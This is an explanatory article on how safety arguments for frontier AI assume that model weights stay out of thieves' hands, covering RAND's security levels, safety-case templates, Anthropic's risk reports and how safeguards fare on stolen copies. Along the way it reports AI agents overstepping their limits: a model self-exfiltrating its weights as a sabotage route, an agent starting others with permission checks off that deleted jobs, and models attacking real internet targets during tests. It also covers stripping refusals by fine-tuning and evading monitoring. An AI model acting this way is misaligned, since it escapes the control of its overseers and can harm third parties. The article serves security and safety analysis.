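# AI safety arguments that assume model weights cannot be stolen

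## What are model weights, and what do RAND's security levels measure?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a fixed layout of arithmetic operations (its architecture) and a very long list of these numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other developers keep the weights of their most capable models, called frontier models, on servers they control. Customers send text to these models and get text back, without getting access to the weights.

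Developers put deployment safeguards between the customer and the model: filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring for misuse. When a developer argues that a model with dangerous skills is still safe to offer, the argument often rests on these safeguards. They work only on copies that the developer runs, so someone who steals the weights can run a copy without them. The argument therefore also depends on how hard the weights are to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, provides the usual measure. The report, published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, sorts attackers into five classes and defences into five matching levels.

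### What a thief gets, and what else a thief needs

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. RAND's report puts the training cost of GPT-4 at a reported $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. It estimates that running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

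Besides the weights file, RAND says a thief needs enough computing power for inference (running the finished model) and knowledge of the model's architecture. An engineer could memorize the architecture, and a thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights. RAND's list omits the software needed to serve the model and the engineers to adapt it. Frontier weights run to terabytes, too much for a single chip, so the software must spread the model over many chips, and the engineers must make it work with a design they have no documentation for. Free software already does much of this for openly published models. A government or a large company could probably do the remaining work with some effort, but a lone hacker might not be able to.

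The loss is also permanent. A developer can cancel a password or close an account, but it can't delete a file from someone else's disk, and whoever holds that file can easily copy it again. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. In its notes, RAND cites a Meta language model that spread online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

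Copying weights out of the developer's systems is called exfiltration, or self-exfiltration if the model does it. The thief may well be an insider, meaning an employee, contractor or partner with legitimate access to systems that hold or process the weights.

### What weight theft is not

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers to a large number of questions. This copies some of the other model's capability without taking its weights. RAND counts distillation among the ways of attacking weights because it covers "mimicry" as well as theft. The two are still worth distinguishing, because securing the servers does not prevent distillation, and distillation campaigns mostly affect plans that depend on staying ahead of a rival. Model extraction, a related technique, involves working out the weights themselves from a model's answers, which would be theft. Researchers have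 recovered one component, the embedding matrices, of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole model this way. Some thought it very easy, and others thought it obviously infeasible.

Unauthorised use through an account differs from stealing the weights. Someone logs in with a stolen password or a false name, or finds a prompt that gets the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The model still runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can read the logs, ban the account and tighten the filter, none of which is possible with a stolen copy.

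Research secrets are the know-how behind the models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares their theft with the theft of weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. A thief who takes a training method still needs chips, data and talent to make a model, but can reuse the method in every later generation. A method can also leak in conversation, unlike a terabyte file of weights. The paper sets out a separate scale for research secrets, with five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) matched to the same five classes of attacker that RAND uses for weights.

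### Where custody enters a safety argument

A safety argument is any reasoned claim, backed by evidence, that the risk from a model is acceptably low. A safety case is a formal safety argument that sets out a main claim, sub-claims and evidence for a stated use of the system.

Take an invented example. A developer has a model that could give a novice real help in making a pathogen, and it wants to sell access through a website. Its main claim is that doing so adds very little to the risk of a biological attack. Under that it puts three sub-claims:

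1. A classifier, a second model that reads requests and answers, blocks nearly all the dangerous ones. Evidence: hired testers spent 1,000 hours attacking it and found two ways round.
2. Staff find and ban users who keep trying. Evidence: in drills they caught such accounts within a day.
3. Engineers close each newly discovered hole within a week. Evidence: the record of past repairs.

All three can be true and the main claim can still be false, because it needs a fourth premise: people can reach the model only through the website. That premise is the custody assumption, and it is easy to overlook, since none of the evidence bears on it. The testers could put in another 10,000 hours and learn nothing about who can read the file server. A careful safety case would make custody a sub-claim of its own and give evidence for it. (An inability argument, which holds that the model could not help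 with a pathogen even with every filter off, leans on custody much less.)

Evidence for the fourth premise has to show which attackers the weights are safe from, because security depends on the attacker. For example, a building that keeps out burglars may not keep out an intelligence service.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were government security specialists, people from the security industry, independent AI experts with experience at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

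With their help, RAND first defined five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, which are classes of attacking operations ranked by their people, time, money and access. It then listed attack vectors, which are ways to get at weights. A vector made the list if RAND found evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several reported uses that are not public. The list has 38 vectors in nine groups. In the table, a zero-day is a software flaw its maker does not yet know about, and an air gap is the physical separation of a network from the internet.

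| Group | Vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Old flaws on machines without the patch; known flaws with no full patch; individual zero-days; zero-days in bulk |
| Compromised credentials (4) | Social engineering; password guessing; exposed credentials; using one foothold to gain wider access |
| Undermining access control (4) | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; code flaws; stolen secrets that break a whole protocol |
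| Bypassing security altogether (3) | Configuration mistakes; extra, less secure copies; weaker alternative logins |
| AI-specific (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software; sabotage of its supply chain; prompts that trigger code; model extraction; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Crossing an air gap; side channels such as stray electromagnetic signals; wiretaps |
| Physical access (7) | Reaching the machines; planting devices; reaching devices elsewhere; evading entry controls; defeating hardware protection; armed break-in; military takeover |
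| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors with access to information |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery; extortion; planted job candidates; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation itself approved |

RAND worked with the experts to score each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker. A score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation could carry out that step against an average technology company with only basic protection. The step has to bring the attacker closer to the weights but need not deliver them, so a score is not a probability of theft. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company can defend itself well against criminals and still have no protection against some attacks by states.

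RAND used these scores to assign defences to security levels, generally placing each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack vector it blocks. It adjusted the lists in several rounds with the experts. Each level includes all the defences of the levels below it. The resources in the third column come from the 2024 definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full.

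| Level | Attacks it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some benchmark measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of access to the weights; software updates within two weeks |
| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware security keys; an outside penetration test |
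| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff; at most 20 people able to make copies; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; no phones or other digital devices near the weights; four independent layers of security |
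| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top such institutions (OC5) | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge, for several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | A completely isolated network, except for production use; hardware and software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources; eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3. RAND explicitly excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model, though it says they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A safety argument that cites SL2 security therefore does not address theft by a disgruntled engineer.

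SL4 limits outgoing data so that copying out the weights would take years, but the protection depends on how small a useful copy can be. RAND suggests that all connections together should let out no more than, for example, 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model that uses 16 bits for each weight, the cap is 50 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take twenty years. But a thief can round every weight to 4 bits, which RAND notes still gives decent performance, and this shrinks the model to 250 gigabytes. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND thinks that even a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the rounded weights is 62.5 gigabytes, which would take fifteen months to copy out. For this reason, when discussing a similar SL3 limit, RAND advises assuming that the weights are at least ten times smaller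 than the file.

### The gap between SL4 and SL5

The attacks that define SL4 and SL5, called OC4 and OC5, both include operations by the leading state agencies. The two levels differ in how much priority an agency gives to stealing the weights, rather than in which countries are attacking. OC4 operations are routine for such an agency, since the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 of them a year. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most, with ten times the people and a hundred times the money. Both budgets cover only the operation itself and exclude the tools, zero-days and access that a state has built up over decades. For this reason, RAND warns against judging security by what an attack would cost to mount from nothing.

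The two levels are also worded differently. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones. A developer at SL4 could therefore fairly argue that a leading state's ordinary attempt would probably fail, but not that the weights are safe from that state, because the state may decide to try harder, and the scale does not estimate how high a priority any model is for any government.

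RAND's analysis of state attackers also mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. According to RAND, protecting weights is much harder than the levels indicate when a developer's own government uses its powers against companies in its territory.

### How firm the levels are

Each level has a definition, which names the attacks a system should stop, and a benchmark, which lists the measures that the experts thought would probably be the minimum needed to stop them. A company might adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal gang, perhaps through a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. It might also meet the definition with different measures. RAND says the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it expected to correct them over time. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report,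 describes the benchmarks as "preliminary" in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

Some of the numbers look like first guesses. For the one-terabyte model above, the SL4 cap comes to 50 gigabytes a year, while the SL5 benchmark allows 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network. SL5 is not really laxer, because it keeps the SL4 controls and requires several people to approve anything that leaves. But RAND says the SL4 threshold needs more research.

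The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details on SL3, and disagreed about nearly everything important on SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures were already enough to stop every class of attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They argued over whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the low tens, and over whether limits on outgoing data are extremely useful or both useless and ruinous for legitimate work. They also disagreed much more about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can. RAND suspects that its report understates what the strongest attackers can do, because many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

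RAND (2024) wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and that the full set of measures would probably require help from the national security community. A commercial model has to answer customers over the internet, and RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model with such a connection against the most capable attackers. The missing measures might take around five years to develop and deploy. One expert told RAND that even classified networks that are supposed to have no link to the internet have communicated with it about 300 times a year. However, a later RAND study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, concludes that developers could use proven technology to build highly secure sites for running finished models, provided they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who may enter.

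## Which published safety arguments assume the weights stay with the developer?

Safety arguments based on deployment safeguards depend almost entirely on the developer keeping the weights, while inability arguments depend on it very little. Researchers have published templates for both kinds of argument, and Anthropic has used both to justify releasing its models.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) explains what a safety case for an AI system would contain. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) drafts an argument that a model is unable to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) drafts an argument that rests on safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a wider strategy.

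Anthropic's documents concern models that people use. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 might work against the company from inside. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated February and written under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, covers four kinds of catastrophe. A second Risk Report followed in August, and two blog posts discuss it at length. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on rud.is, focuses on the report's security content, and *Anthropic Risk Report*, on thezvi, evaluates its reasoning claim by claim.

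| Argument | How it treats theft | Quotation or section |
|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues: general guide | Depends on the setting the developer names | "safe enough in a given operational context" |
| Goemans and colleagues: cyber inability | Custody matters little, if the tests match what a thief could do | "does not have capabilities posing unacceptable cyber risks" |
| Clymer and colleagues: misuse safeguards | Custody is a premise of the calculation | "estimating the effort required to evade them" |
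| Shah and colleagues: Google DeepMind's strategy | Security is a measure of its own, beside the safeguards | "robust security, access restrictions, monitoring" |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Theft by people is out of scope; self-exfiltration is a sub-claim | Sections 1, 6.5 and 8.5 |
| Anthropic, February: sabotage | Self-exfiltration is a sub-claim, and hard-to-steal weights are a stated premise | Sections 2.6.5 and 2.7 |
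| Anthropic, February: automated research | A future concern; the argument rests on inability | Sections 3.5 and 3.6 |
| Anthropic, February: known weapons, weaker models | The argument allows for full access | "even if fully accessible to them" (4.6.1) |
| Anthropic, February: known weapons, stronger models | A sub-claim with its own evidence; states and some insiders are out of scope | Sections 4.5.2.7, 4.6.2.3, 7.6 and 7.8 |
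| Anthropic, February: novel weapons | Rests on inability, with a caveat about thieves who retrain the model | Sections 5.4 and 5.9 |
| Anthropic, August, according to rud.is | States and sophisticated insiders are out of scope | Appendix 6.4 |

### How the research templates handle theft

Buhl and colleagues adopt the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They define it as a case that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. A developer that names its own website as the context can therefore leave stolen copies out of the case. Describing only its own site is much less of a problem for a nuclear operator, because a reactor cannot be copied quickly. If an AI developer makes no claim about custody of the weights, a regulator reading its safety case would have to ask for one.

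Goemans and colleagues start from risk models, which are accounts of how an AI system could make cyberattacks worse. They use these to derive proxy tasks, which stand in for real attacks, and then define the settings in which testers run the tasks. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that it lacks the dangerous capability.

An argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability can still depend on the developer keeping the weights, because of how the model was tested. A thief can train the refusals out of a stolen model, build better tools around it and take as long as needed. If a model fails at a dangerous task in testing, that result applies to a stolen copy only if the testers gave the model similar training, tools and time. The result can also become outdated as tools improve. The developer can test its model again, but if the model can now do the task, the developer can't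 withdraw the stolen copy.

The inability argument is getting hard to make for cyberattacks. Anthropic's pre-release tests found that its model Mythos 5 was a meaningful leap in offensive skill, according to rud.is. OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer in that position has to argue from safeguards instead, which assumes that the weights stay in its custody.

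Google DeepMind's strategy against misuse lists security alongside access restrictions, monitoring and safety measures in the model. A safety case built on that list would include an argument about weight theft. But the list describes an aim and is not evidence of how well the company protects any particular model.

### Where a stolen copy escapes the misuse calculation

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help people do serious harm if it had no safeguards. The developer hires a red team (testers who play the attacker) to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. It uses this estimate in a quantitative "uplift model" to calculate how much the extra effort discourages misuse. It keeps the calculation running during deployment so that it can respond quickly when the risk rises.

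Here is a simplified example with invented figures. Suppose 100 people a year want to carry out an attack. Ten would spend up to 200 days on it, 30 would spend up to 60, and the other 60 would give up after 10. The work takes 150 days without AI, so ten people could finish it. An unguarded assistant cuts that to 40 days, so 40 people could. The red team finds that the safeguards add 80 days, which attackers spend hunting for prompts that work and replacing banned accounts. The work then takes 120 days, and only ten people could finish it. In this example, the guarded assistant doesn't increase that number above what it would be without AI, so the developer can call the added risk low.

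| Step | On the developer's service | With a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team the safeguards | 80 extra days | No extra days |
| Count who could finish | 10 people | Up to 40, if all of them can get the copy |
| Watch for new jailbreaks and misuse | A running estimate of risk | No data |
| Repair the holes | The extra days return | The copy stays as it was |

The red team's figure doesn't apply to anyone who has a stolen copy of the model. The running estimate could also mislead the developer. If would-be attackers left the service to use the stolen copy, the developer would see fewer attempts and might conclude that its safeguards were working better.

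The number of people who could finish with no safeguards (40 in the example) still applies if the weights are stolen. A developer could start from that number and add a branch to the calculation for people who hold a stolen copy. The developer would also need to estimate how likely a theft is and who would end up with the weights. Red-teaming the safeguards can't provide either estimate.

### Anthropic's sabotage argument

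Anthropic defines sabotage as an AI model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe, for example by inserting hidden weaknesses into code or undermining safety research. The Anthropic report on Opus 4.6 covers only threats "caused largely by model actions" and excludes those in which deliberate human harm plays a central part. Its argument therefore doesn't cover a spy who copies the weights.

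The report still has an appendix on weight security, because one of its eight routes to catastrophe is self-exfiltration. Anthropic reprinted the argument almost unchanged in its February Risk Report. The model would copy its own weights, or another model's, to an outside server and then earn or steal enough to keep itself running. Anthropic gives five reasons why this is unlikely to end in catastrophe and grades each one:

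| Reason | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|
| Monitoring would probably catch a failed attempt | Moderate |
| The model shows no hidden goals that would lead it to try | Moderate |
| Even a successful escape would probably do limited harm | Moderate |
| Extra security protects the weights | Weak |
| The model would struggle to pay for itself and keep running | Weak |

Anthropic relies little on security in this part of its argument. It expects the limits on outgoing data mainly to slow an escape and make it easier to detect.

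The claim of limited harm is in tension with another claim in the same passage, that an escaped copy could make human misuse more likely. Anthropic writes that bad actors might steal the copy from a server with weaker protection than Anthropic's own, and that this risk exists even if the model fails to operate by itself. The harm from an escape would then include whatever people could do with an unguarded copy, which Anthropic treats as a serious matter in its chapter on biological weapons. The grade of "moderate" seems to cover only what the model would do alone.

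The February report also has a table of claims that a new discovery could overturn. One of them is the custody assumption in plain words: "Our ordinary security measures make model weight exfiltration difficult". Anthropic says it would doubt this claim if a model not much more capable than Opus 4.6 proved able to take weights or similar data, or if the company found further weaknesses that made a secret theft easier. Few safety arguments name their custody premise and also say what would count against it. (A reader who wants the details will find a pointer to appendix 7.12, which doesn't exist. The material is in appendix 7.8.)

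Later evidence weakens the case for detection. In February, Anthropic's automatic monitoring covered at least 10 percent of prompts from most staff who used its coding tool. According to rud.is, the August report describes an employee whom this monitoring didn't cover, who gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) an open-ended job on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start others with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletion. It has since added controls that would very likely block the same mistake, but monitoring still doesn't cover all staff or all use of sensitive clusters.

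Despite these gaps, a model might still be unable to get its weights out, because it would have to copy terabytes past network limits that work whether or not anyone reads its reasoning. But monitoring was one of the three stronger reasons in February, and an agent that nobody logs could try and fail several times without anyone noticing.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for this category from "very low" to "low". According to rud.is, the main cause was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models. The institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with normal safeguards off and internet access on. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution.

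The August argument about self-exfiltration again depends on catching the model and limiting the damage, as thezvi describes it, and the blogger accepts neither part. To question detection, thezvi points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The blogger also sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would do little damage. Axios describes Model 2 as an unreleased model, apparently stronger than Mythos, that Anthropic's staff use heavily. The objection about damage seems fair, since it is harder to argue that an escaped copy would do little harm when the model is more capable.

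### Anthropic's argument about chemical and biological weapons

The February chapter on known chemical and biological weapons covers theft in the most detail. The threat is an individual or small group with limited resources who uses a model to make a weapon that already exists. Anthropic divides its models into two tiers of protection, ASL-2 and ASL-3 (AI Safety Level), which don't correspond to RAND's SL2 and SL3.

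The weaker models have ASL-2 protection, and Claude Sonnet 4 is the most capable one the chapter considers. Anthropic argues that these models add little risk because they could not help attackers much, "even if fully accessible to them", so the argument still holds if someone steals the weights.

Anthropic relies on ASL-3 protections for its stronger models, including Opus 4.6. Besides using the classifiers, it pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak (a trick that works on nearly any question in a field) and vets customers who need the filters off. The protections also include weight security. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in 2025, it described the protections as safeguards against universal jailbreaks plus security against "non-state threat actors".

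The February report lists eight ways an attacker could get sustained help from a model. It rates a publicly known universal jailbreak as the most likely. Two of the others involve theft, and excluding states affects the two differently.

In one case, the attacker steals the weights and uses them. Anthropic replies that this would be "very challenging for the majority of attackers". Its claim leaves out states, which is reasonable here because the chapter is about small groups without much money. It also leaves out "sophisticated insiders", which is harder to defend because a member of a small group could work at Anthropic. The company's definition of that term covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can ask for temporary access, so it could include an ordinary engineer and not only the trained spies the term suggests.

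In the other scenario, someone other than the attacker steals the weights and makes an unguarded model widely available. That means the thief could well be a state, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its security would stop one. Anthropic also argues that the thief would have to offer the model without Anthropic finding out and having it shut down. That might work against a website selling access, but not against files that people pass around privately or a host in a country where Anthropic has no legal reach. A state does seem unlikely to release a stolen model deliberately, since it would have good reasons to keep it secret. A leak from the thief's servers is more plausible, and Anthropic doesn't mention that possibility in its published reasoning.

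The two halves of the ASL-3 case also rest on different kinds of evidence. For the classifiers, Anthropic reports more than 100 active hackers a month trying to break them. It had earlier estimated that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and it now says it knows of none in more than six months. It also admits that fixing the jailbreaks it found privately took longer than it had hoped. For the weights, it lists ten controls:

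- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive networks
- a second employee's approval for access to weights
- only approved software on staff devices
- hardware security keys
- only approved devices on systems that hold weights
- blocks on storing weights outside the protected area
- hourly logins for privileged accounts
- separation between networks
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- refusal of sensitive operations from unapproved locations

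Anthropic's measures are sensible, and several resemble RAND's benchmarks. But the public report doesn't estimate how likely a theft is or include results from attempts to defeat these measures, as it does for the classifiers.

Anthropic nonetheless concludes that it meets the standard it recommends for the whole industry. That standard requires a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause catastrophe through the product "or via theft of model weights". It covers only individuals and small teams, so a developer can meet it without any defence against states. The overall rating in February was "very low but not negligible".

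### Inability arguments that lean on custody later

In the February report's chapter on novel weapons, meaning agents more damaging than any known, the safety argument is Anthropic's judgment that Opus 4.6 could not substantially help even a well-resourced team. Anthropic rates the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty". Some test results come close to contradicting that judgment. The model crossed the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks and beat the human baseline on a test of creative biology. It did worse in a trial where experts used it to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic treats 1.8 or more as enough to rule out the capability.

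Anthropic notes that it deliberately removed some training data to make the model less dangerous, which also lowered its test scores. Someone with the weights could plausibly retrain the model to undo the removal, so a competent thief might end up with a more capable model than the one tested.

Anthropic does account for theft in one way, by running its dangerous-capability tests on a version of each production model trained to rarely refuse. This measures the worst case "if the model were stolen or misused", and is much more informative about a stolen copy than testing the public version would be. But it also creates another set of weights to guard, and a thief who took them would get a model with most of the refusals already removed.

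Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for any future model that crosses the threshold for novel weapons. The inability argument would no longer apply to such a model, and Anthropic would have to protect the weights from far stronger attackers than ASL-3 is meant to stop. In February, the company said that defending against states needed more investment than it had yet made.

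The chapter on automated research also assumes that the weights stay with Anthropic. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up science, especially AI research, enough to upset the balance of power between countries. It rated the risk as very low because Opus 4.6 could not take over the work of its researchers. Anthropic mentions theft only as something that will matter more as models improve.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined this chapter in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review did not assess weight security, and none of the five claims it examined or the recommendations it made is about theft. METR mainly criticised the survey of 16 Anthropic staff on which much of the argument relied. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available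 answer was a chance below 50 percent, which can't support a rating of "very low". METR still agreed with the rating, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a field of research.

METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. For example, people might choose the direction while models did all the engineering and analysis. A rival lab could therefore benefit from stealing a model long before it passed Anthropic's test for full automation. An inability argument that only rules out full automation doesn't cover this risk, even if it is correct.

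### What changed in August 2026

The August report did not change which attackers Anthropic's security is meant to stop. According to rud.is, the report lists cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies as covered by ASL-3, but excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use chains of new software flaws. Anthropic now adds that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the higher bar of stopping those excluded attackers.

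It also gives reasons to expect that weights will become harder to protect. New computing sites are coming online with uneven security, and attackers are improving faster than defences. Anthropic's own safeguards also increase the incentive to steal the weights, because stricter customer checks and obstacles to distillation make it harder to get an unguarded model any other way. If that is right, better classifiers strengthen a misuse argument where customers are concerned, but they also weaken its assumption that the weights won't be stolen.

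The biggest gap is cyberattacks. As rud.is points out, they are not among the Risk Report's threat models, though they explain more of the changes in the August report than anything else. They have no rating, so there is no formal argument to check for the assumption that the weights stay with the developer. That assumption clearly matters here, because Mythos 5 is available by invitation only, while the public model, Fable 5, has identical weights and broader filters, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5.

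The August report also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from outside contractors who rated the model's answers ran without the classifiers that block biological misuse. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, judged this lapse more serious than the change in the misalignment rating. Anthropic could search the transcripts it had retained, but it would have no transcripts from a stolen model. According to rud.is, the search found 62 flagged exchanges from outside Anthropic's official testing, none of which the company judged to be concerning misuse.

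### What an outside reader can't check

Anthropic redacted several passages related to safeguards from the February report, citing public safety. Section 4.5.2.8, which immediately follows the section on weight security, is missing even from the table of contents. One of the eight ways to get help from a model and all of appendix 7.7 are also missing. Readers outside Anthropic can't tell whether any of this missing material is about theft. Anthropic also cut part of its reasoning on how it would respond if someone made a stolen model available, and a note on the rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights.

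Anthropic redacted more security detail in the August report than in the February one. In February, only one of the ten controls carried a redaction notice. In August, according to rud.is, Anthropic had removed caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. A missing caveat about the limits on outgoing data would matter a great deal, while one about hardware keys on a few test accounts might not matter at all.

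Developers have good reasons to keep such details private, since a list of exceptions would help a thief. The usual remedy is to let a reviewer see everything. For its *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic said it would show the redacted text to some outside reviewers and ask whether the cuts were appropriate. In March 2026, METR received the full version, which included five passages missing from the public one. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found the evidence generally clear.

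The sabotage report is the one that puts theft by people out of scope. The February report's chapter on known chemical and biological weapons has a separate sub-claim about theft, and METR says it did not review the report's sections on such weapons. A trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but, according to thezvi, did not.

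## Which safeguards still work on a stolen model?

Whether a safeguard survives theft depends mostly on where it is implemented. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the developer needs over where the model runs. Account checks and bans require the developer to be able to turn customers away, while filters and monitors require access to what passes between the user and the model. Refusal training and the removal of dangerous material from training data change the weights, so a thief copies their effects too.

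Dombrowski and colleagues wrote about open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. Nobody has published tests on a stolen frontier model, so the evidence has to come from these open models, most of which are much smaller. This evidence may make a stolen model look safer than it would be, because a developer that plans to publish weights can prepare, for example by giving auditors full access beforehand or releasing to small groups first. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that stolen weights would carry similar risks "but potentially without any of the mitigations".

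### Safeguards that stop at once

A stolen model is no longer protected by the developer's classifiers, account checks and usage monitoring, and it doesn't receive later fixes. The developer also can't oversee what the stolen copy does or shut it down.

One part of the monitoring, the watch on forums and black markets, would keep working. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes working with outside firms that look for jailbreaks there. Those firms might notice someone selling the model, which would alert Anthropic to the theft but wouldn't disable the copy.

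A theft could also weaken the safeguards on the developer's own service. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in similar closed models, where those models' developers can't monitor the search. A thief with a copy of the closed model itself could presumably do this better, though the thief might not have the service's classifiers, which are separate models.

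### Refusals

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A stolen copy initially refuses whatever the original refused, but the thief can remove this behavior with further training. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on SL5, considers losing both these refusals and control over who uses the model much worse than losing the intellectual property.

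Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and still did as well on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, writing in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), cites a case where it cost less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of another model, with 70 billion weights, to about one percent. His group also tested two downloadable models whose safety training had been stripped out. One complied with 89 percent of requests for help with terrorism, and the other with all of them.

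Hadley also warns that stripping can make a model worse at its job, and that the outcome is uncertain for the largest models. A thief might therefore end up with an obedient model that isn't much use. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, counting a result only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a broad knowledge test. Every model still had at least one serious failure, with a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without that limit, some models looked even more harmful but had lost much of the skill that would make their help dangerous. A careless thief could spoil the model this way, but one who tries several methods and checks the results probably wouldn't. The 21 models had at most about 8 billion parameters, although the team also ran tests on models of 32 and 70 billion.

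Removing refusals also exposes more dangerous capability in larger models. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied each model's score on questions about dangerous subjects by the share of harmful requests it complied with, before and after its refusals were removed. The gap widened with size in a family of Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. A large model's low failure rate on refusal tests can therefore be a very poor guide to what a stolen copy would do.

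### Inability

An inability argument can outlast a theft, provided the developer's tests allowed for the extra training, tools and time that a thief could add.

Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how capable a determined attacker could make gpt-oss in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and at least $1 million for computing, and could retrain a finished model but not build one from scratch. The team used OpenAI's best internal training methods to make the model as capable as possible in both areas.

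In biology, the retrained model improved on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3, an OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led on that one by a single point. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models scored about the same. The retrained model also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The inability argument for gpt-oss therefore still held after a serious attempt to refute it.

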